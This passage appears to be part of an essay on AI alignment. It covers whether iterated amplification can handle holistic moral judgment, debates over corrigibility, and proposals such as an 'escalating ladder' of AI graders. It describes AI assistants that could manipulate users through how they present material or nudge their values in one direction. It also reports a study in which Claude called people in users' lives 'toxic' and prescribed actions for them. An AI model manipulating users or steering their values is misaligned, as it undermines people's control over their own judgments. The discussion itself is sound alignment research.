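Experiments that use subquestions on moral cases began with Jin and colleagues in 2022. They studied when people think it is acceptable to break a rule, and asked a language model a series of questions, such as what the rule is for and who would be better or worse off. This brought the model's answers closer to people's. Each question followed the earlier ones in the same text, so the model always had the whole case in its input.

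A result on a partly moral task supports the same conclusion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues mention that AlKhamissi and colleagues (2022) greatly improved a model's ability to detect hate speech by dividing the task into several smaller ones. Deciding whether a remark is hateful takes some moral sense, but hate speech has a definition that someone can split into parts, while the daughter's question has no such definition.

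Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested 12 open models on four sets of moral questions. Asking for reasons before the verdict made every family of models more accurate. The most helpful prompts either told the model to reason from first principles or combined a list of basic human values with care ethics, a theory that emphasises empathy and duties within relationships. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that ordinary step-by-step methods fall short in ethics because values conflict and norms are ambiguous. Their prompts gave the model a way of looking at the whole case, which is closer to asking how to approach a question than to dividing it into parts.

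They also trained small models on the written reasoning and verdicts of larger ones, and the small models became better at moral questions. This supports the idea that a model can learn moral judgment through distillation, although X would not see the kind of written reasoning these small models were trained on.

The most informative test is by Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. They gave 100 moral scenarios to six OpenAI models, including GPT-5, and measured how often the models gave the benchmark's answer. They varied whether the models answered freely or followed four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, look at it from several perspectives, and combine these into a judgment. They also varied whether the models could draw on any ethical theory or only one, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics of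 duty.

| | Any theory | One theory only |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

The steps raised the model's score by seven points when it could mix theories, and not at all when it couldn't. A holist could take this as support, since working in stages helped only when the model could keep drawing on different kinds of consideration. A defender could reply that structure does improve moral judgment, which amplification requires. Both readings are fair, but the gain is modest and the benchmark's answers are only other people's opinions.

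Huang and colleagues examined about 3,600 answers from three models. All three leaned most towards utilitarianism at the step that asked for several perspectives, perhaps because its wording prompted them to add up costs and benefits. If so, a neutral-sounding subquestion can introduce a moral theory into an amplification tree without anyone choosing it.

In each of these experiments, a single model saw the whole scenario at every step, so none of them tests isolated nodes. They show that a judge who sees everything can benefit from working in stages, which even a strict holist could accept. No one has tested what happens when the helper with the gas question knows nothing about the promise, though people's answers to moral dilemmas clearly shift when one detail changes. The obvious next step is to repeat Radhakrishnan and colleagues' comparison of shared and separate contexts on moral cases.

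### The dispute over human organisations

Both sides also cite the record of companies, governments and other organisations. Christiano and colleagues point out that organisations often do far better than individuals, and take this to support their key assumption that a person can coordinate several copies of X to outperform a single copy.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2022, in a deliberately one-sided rant. Wentworth argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly people divide up intellectual problems. Wentworth also argued that bureaucracies work poorly even though most officials are decent and want to help, because coordinating people is hard and good ways to divide work are rare. One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract and hires a lawyer. The owner knows what the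 business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract. For centuries, people could have made plenty of money by solving that problem.

Wentworth also cited the relay experiment. A participant had said that the shared documents were mostly useless, and that one person would eventually ignore them and solve the problem in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans report more mixed results, including one problem where players quickly built on one another's work.

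Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH for other reasons, thought Wentworth was too confident. Economists mostly attribute organisations' inefficiency to their members' conflicting interests, which copies of one person don't have. An unlimited tree also has unlimited free labour, so it can use explanations and checks that a company couldn't afford. Another commenter added that one AI model fills every position in the tree, so designers need to work out a good procedure only once, whereas a company has to train each employee in it.

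Wentworth answered that small start-ups whose staff share a goal still have trouble coordinating. People also hide evidence against their own answers out of habit, and copies of them would do the same. In a large tree, the messages that spread furthest may be the ones people most want to pass on, whether or not they are true.

Another participant gave an example of a problem that shared goals can't fix. Early in the pandemic, the members of a shared house spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could safely do, although they trusted one another completely. They then agreed on a price for infection risk, which each person paid to the house for the risks they took, and the negotiations nearly stopped. The difficulty had been that nobody knew how much an outing was worth to someone else, not that anyone was selfish, and the price conveyed that worth in one number.

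Holists have the same kind of problem in mind. The helper with the gas question wants to help and has no career to protect, but still gives the danger the wrong weight. Free labour can reduce the problem by letting helpers exchange more questions. But the house could set a price because its members agreed on infection risk as a common unit and on what it was worth, and no such unit exists for a promise, a danger and a daughter's exhaustion.

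An engineer in the same discussion described a pattern that is harder for defenders to answer. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they keep explaining things to each other until each understands most of the project. If a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time instead, the project would collapse. Courts are similar in that expert witnesses answer narrow questions about handwriting or blood, but every juror hears the whole case. That fits the reply that treats subanswers as advice, but gives little support to a tree in which nobody sees everything.

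### A test of the objection itself

The most direct test of the holism objection would be to have the same people judge moral cases both whole and through a tree of subquestions, and then compare both sets of verdicts with what those people conclude after long reflection. Those conclusions would serve as the benchmark, so the experiment would need no outside standard of moral truth.

A workable version might run like this:

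1. Researchers write 60 cases of several pages each, in 30 pairs. The two cases in a pair are almost identical, but one contains a detail that changes how much something else matters, like the father's remark about his kitchen.
2. Each participant gives a quick verdict on ten cases after reading them in full. For ten others, the participant works at the top of a tree and sends subquestions to helpers who know nothing else about the case. For the last ten, the participant gives no early verdict. Chance decides which cases go where, except that nobody gets both cases of a pair.
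3. Some weeks later, each participant spends a full day on each case, with all the documents and no time limit on any single thought, and writes down a final verdict.
4. The researchers count how often each kind of early verdict agrees with the final one.

The ten cases without an early verdict are included because people tend to stick to their first answer. If final verdicts given after a tree differ systematically from final verdicts on the same cases with no early verdict, the tree has influenced the standard it is supposed to meet.

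A second tree, whose helpers can all read the full case, would let researchers measure the harm from isolating helpers separately from the benefit of having more people. It would also address the objection that a tree uses more labour than one quick reader. The helpers can't be copies of the participant, but researchers could approximate copies by having participants answer subquestions from other cases beforehand and matching each participant with helpers whose answers are similar.

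Suppose quick whole-case verdicts agree with the final ones 70% of the time and verdicts from the tree agree 60% of the time. The researchers would need about 350 verdicts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That would take 35 people judging ten cases each way, and somewhat more because one person's verdicts are not independent. At a day per case, 35 people would spend 1,050 days on reflection. This is expensive, but much cheaper than training a frontier model on a method that might not work.

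A holist should predict that the tree does about as well as whole reading on the plain cases and clearly worse on the paired cases that contain the crucial detail. A defender who treats subanswers as advice should predict that the tree does at least as well on both, provided that the person at the top also reads the case. If the case is too long for that person to read, the defender has to rely on the helpers to find the detail. The researchers could vary the length of the documents to see when the helpers start to miss it.

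## Whether the scheme has to settle moral questions at all

Suppose that experiment goes badly for the tree, and isolated helpers keep missing the remark about the kitchen. A defender of amplification can then accept the holism objection and deny that it matters much. On this view the scheme only has to produce assistants that help people think, and the people keep the moral judgment. The argument has four premises:

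1. An assistant can help someone with a moral question without answering it.
2. Amplification can produce an assistant that wants to help in this way, even if its own moral judgment is poor.
3. Someone with such help judges moral questions at least as well as the same person would alone.
4. The scheme never promised more than that.

### What the agenda leaves out

Premise 4 has good support. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the agenda does not aim to build assistants that make centuries of philosophical progress or solve the value specification problem, which is to state what people value precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. Zhu adds that assistants could still help people with such work. A team of 1,000 competent people could make substantial progress on it in ten years, and an assistant might bring similar benefits sooner and more cheaply. Zhu regards the possibility of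 philosophically incompetent people running the world as an extremely important problem, but a separate one from keeping AI systems under their operators' control.

Christiano calls the property such an assistant needs corrigibility, which means helping the user while leaving the user in control. He thinks it has a simple core. An assistant needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they would hate to be manipulated by it, whereas the right verdict on a promise may depend on any detail of the case. He also expects a fairly corrigible assistant to want to become more corrigible. If he is right, the holist's reasons for thinking that moral verdicts are hard to learn don't apply to corrigibility.

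Christiano took this position in 2018, in the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. He wrote that people who need a moral answer quickly may get it wrong with or without an AI system's help, and that he was not holding out hope for "the kind of AI that eliminates the possibility of moral error".

A defender who retreats to assistance gives up the claim that HCH specifies a person's enlightened judgment about ethics, but no longer has to show that long reflection has moral authority.

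### The valet and the photo albums

Armstrong's post attacks premise 1. In its example, an ageing billionaire wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can favour one grandnephew by putting flattering pictures of him on top. An honest valet would ask which qualities the billionaire cares about and choose a representative selection.

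Armstrong then gives three harder versions of the case. In the first, the billionaire says that he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and could gently get him to admit it. In the second, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he has an idealized picture of what he was like then. The valet could serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was. In the third, the billionaire wants to give the money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good, and almost any lesson will shape his values.

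Armstrong argues that a list of forbidden methods won't help, because an AI system that could talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation wouldn't need lies or threats. So corrigibility has to be defined by outcomes, which means comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with some ideal. An assistant that knows this ideal has already largely worked out what people value. Armstrong does allow that the assistant could aim for a range of acceptable outcomes, and says the problem grows as the AI system's decisions become more powerful and cover longer periods.

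Christiano replied that the definition can refer to what the assistant is trying to do. You can ask it what it wants to achieve in the conversation, and if it says it wants you to believe something, you tell it to stop. To escape this test, it would have to lie and keep its other answers consistent with the lie, which is a much more blatant failure than a slanted choice of photos. Armstrong answered that a manipulative valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will.

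Rohin Shah also judged corrigibility by the assistant's motive. Suppose the assistant steers the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs. It is corrigible if it does this because it has noticed that he is frugal, but not if it does so because such charities are easier for it to assess. Even then, it would ideally list the arguments that might persuade him and ask which he would want to hear.

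This answers Armstrong's main point, since an assistant doesn't need to know where people ought to end up in order to have no wish to steer them. But any order the valet puts the photographs in favours somebody, whatever the valet intends. So premise 1 is plausible as a claim about motives, but premise 3 is about effects.

### Small errors over many conversations

Dai pressed the point about effects in the same thread. An honest assistant might think you are probably wrong about some value and offer to go through the arguments with you. If it slightly overrates one type of argument and explains things very clearly, you could question it for hours, get only honest answers, and still come away convinced of something false. If corrigibility means serving the user's current values, the assistant would then serve your mistaken ones, and nothing would correct the error. Dai feared that small errors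 of this sort could snowball.

How fast these shifts add up depends on whether they go in the same direction. Suppose each conversation shifts a person's values by one small unit. After 400 conversations, the person is typically about √400 = 20 units from the starting point if the directions are random, but 400 units away if they are all the same. Armstrong hoped that partial safeguards could turn manipulation into a random walk. But Dai's honest assistant has a consistent bias, so its shifts add up to the larger distance, even though it has no bad motive for Christiano's test to find.

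Christiano agreed that corrigibility doesn't solve this, and treated it as a separate problem of lower priority. He argued that a corrigible assistant would at least be cautious about irreversible commitments, and that people's values have always changed. He thought changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries might have altered people's values, in ways they didn't endorse, more than AI will. Dai doubted that caution would work if everything else was moving fast. Dai wanted an assistant as competent in ethics as in science and persuasion, not an infallible one.

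Premise 3 also assumes that people keep making the judgment themselves when an assistant is willing to make it for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for signs that Claude could distort users' beliefs, lead them to delegate value judgments, or act for them in ways that didn't reflect their values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some conversations, Claude called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed what to do about them, without helping users work out what they valued. Some users sent messages that Claude had written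 and later regretted it.

Most of this evidence concerns the potential for harm, since the researchers could seldom see what happened afterwards. Their result about approval is more awkward for the defender: in feedback that users chose to submit, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of positive ratings than the baseline. Christiano proposes training assistants on something close to short-term approval, roughly the score from 1 to 5 that an overseer would give each action. If the overseer's tastes are like those users', the assistant will learn to give verdicts. His overseer is a person with a team of helpers and may be harder to please, but then premise 2 depends on the overseer caring whether users decide for themselves.

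### Whether philosophy falls behind

The fallback leaves moral progress to people, which is a problem if everything else speeds up. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, lists five ways in which AI could go well although a good future depends on hard philosophical questions:

- people solve the questions beforehand;
- people come to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it;
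- AI systems learn that reasoning from people or from simulations of them;
- everyone agrees to halt technology for a long period of reflection;
- AI systems are corrigible, and enough of their users care about getting philosophy right.

The last route is the assistance fallback. Dai thought something would probably go wrong on every route. With corrigible assistants, users may have no idea how to be careful, and an assistant that keeps checking with them may corrupt their values by the way it asks.

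Shah, who was most optimistic about corrigible assistants, replied that these problems seemed "independent of AI". People who want to be more careful already have to work out how, and an assistant could help. A question that would corrupt someone would presumably also corrupt them if they thought of it themselves. And if the best plan is to understand philosophical reasoning first, a person can work on that with a corrigible assistant. Dai answered that understanding philosophical reasoning is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't be able to help much.

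Shah then asked for reasons to think that AI would widen the gap between technological and philosophical progress faster than it would grow anyway. He expected AI systems to have roughly the human mix of abilities. Even if they do, the gap could cause trouble. Suppose technology now advances ten units a decade and philosophy one. If AI makes both five times faster, the gap grows by 45 units a decade instead of 9. People would have the same amount of philosophy for each new technology as before, but far less time to notice a mistake.

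Dai expected worse mainly because experiments catch errors in science and nothing comparable catches them in philosophy. Developers can therefore push AI systems much harder in science, and if a system seemed to help with philosophy, nobody could tell whether it was sending people "off the rails". By the end of the exchange under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Shah granted that Dai had a strong argument. Shah remained optimistic but had removed the optimistic forecast from a newsletter for lack of good arguments.

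### Knowing when to hand a question back

Holism also affects the fallback of leaving moral questions to people, because the assistant has to recognise them first. The helper with the gas question did not have the information that the father had accepted the danger, so it treated its answer as purely factual, when the answer also involved a judgment about whether he may risk his own life. The question about time preferences in the transit example would be just as easy to miss.

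The holism objection has less force against an assistant that hands a moral question back to the user than against one that gives a verdict. To hand the question back, the assistant has to notice that a consideration, such as a father's attitude, might matter, and it can leave open how much. A policy of asking whenever in doubt makes this easier still. But an assistant makes hundreds of small choices in one conversation, such as what to mention first and what to leave out, and it cannot ask about them all.

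In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives three reasons why a very capable AI system may be unable to "just ask the humans". The humans may not understand the situation, there may be no time, or the way the system asks may determine the answer. In the last case, the system can foresee that one presentation will lead the person to say A and another to say B, so by choosing a presentation it also chooses the answer. Deciding which presentation respects the person is a moral judgment about that person and that conversation.

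Carlsmith nevertheless supports much of the fallback. He thinks that most philosophical mistakes are recoverable and that people don't need to solve philosophy now, only to take the next few steps well. The exceptions are mistakes that become permanent, and systematic manipulation could be one. So he wants AI systems that extend concepts such as manipulation to new cases in ways people would endorse on reflection. That requires more moral skill than premise 2 allows for, at least in systems much more capable than their users.

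### The escalating ladder

In 2026 the research organisation Forethought published a conversation between Dai and Fin Moorhouse on whether people must understand philosophical reasoning before trusting AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future. They also discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding and science, and whether a good future needs philosophical agreement or only well-designed institutions.

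In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for Forethought, Matthew Adelstein (who writes as Bentham's Bulldog) takes nearly the opposite view to the assistance fallback. Adelstein thinks AI systems may come to judge moral questions better than people, which would be a reason to hand important decisions over to them. He estimates there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

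One proposed route is an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers grade AI systems on their philosophical skill and developers modify the systems to do better. Most people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, so this should produce systems somewhat better than most philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after. Graders score the quality of the reasoning and try not to reward agreement with their own views. Developers could also build several ladders and trust the conclusions they converge on.

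Like iterated amplification, the ladder uses each generation to train the next, but it doesn't split questions into parts. In Christiano's scheme, the overseer is stronger than the model it trains because a team of helpers has answered the parts. On the ladder, a weaker system grades a stronger one, which works only as long as graders can recognize better arguments than they can produce. Each grader reads a whole argument about a whole case, so premise 1 of the holism objection doesn't apply.

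Holism causes trouble at the grading stage instead. One essay on the daughter's question might carefully weigh the promise, the danger and her exhaustion, while a clumsier one sees that the father's remark about dying early in his own kitchen changes what the other considerations mean. If graders score the reasoning without regard to the conclusion, the first may score higher. To mark it down for missing the remark, they have to judge the case themselves. For a holist like Dancy, seeing what matters in a case is a large part of reasoning well about it, so graders can't assess the reasoning while staying neutral about the verdict. Bentham's Bulldog lets graders treat a sufficiently wrong answer as a sign of bad reasoning, but that helps only with glaring errors.

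The essay also admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally competent, in which case the ladder could lead to different moral views, and that the ability to recognise good moral judgement might at some level stop exceeding the ability to exercise it. In a separate Forethought conversation with Adelstein, Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to.

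The essay describes another plan, by Carl Shulman, as arguably more promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different habits of reasoning, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and trust that one on the rest. But its success on checkable questions would not show that it is reliable on the others, just as the experienced nurse's perfect record on clear cases could not show that her moral sense extends to hard ones.

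### An assistant for the daughter

The fallback is most convincing for a question like the daughter's, where one person has to decide and already knows a lot. A corrigible assistant would start by asking what her father said when he asked for the promise, and explain that his reason might change both what she owes him and how much the danger to him should count. It would treat the neighbours' safety as urgent and suggest a cooker that switches itself off, which would give her time to decide. It would favour steps she can reverse, such as a trial stay before anyone sells the house. It would set out the cases for and against moving him as fairly as it could, and tell her if it had reason to think that the order of the two cases was swaying her.

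She might be too tired for any of this and ask the assistant to decide. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone is not in itself a loss of control, so the assistant could give its opinion, explain its reasons, and leave the choice with her. It shouldn't tell her that a good daughter would keep him at home, or write the letter announcing the decision to her brother in her voice.

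Her father is like Armstrong's senile billionaire, except that he isn't the one asking. An assistant that keeps its user in control keeps the daughter in control, and the promise was his protection against that. The assistant can urge her to talk to him on a good day and to reread his letters, but his interests depend on her good will and on the assistant noticing that he has a say.

If the assistant overlooks the remark about the kitchen, she may remember it, since she knew him for decades before he fell ill. But she may also mistake a clear, well-organised list of considerations for a complete one.
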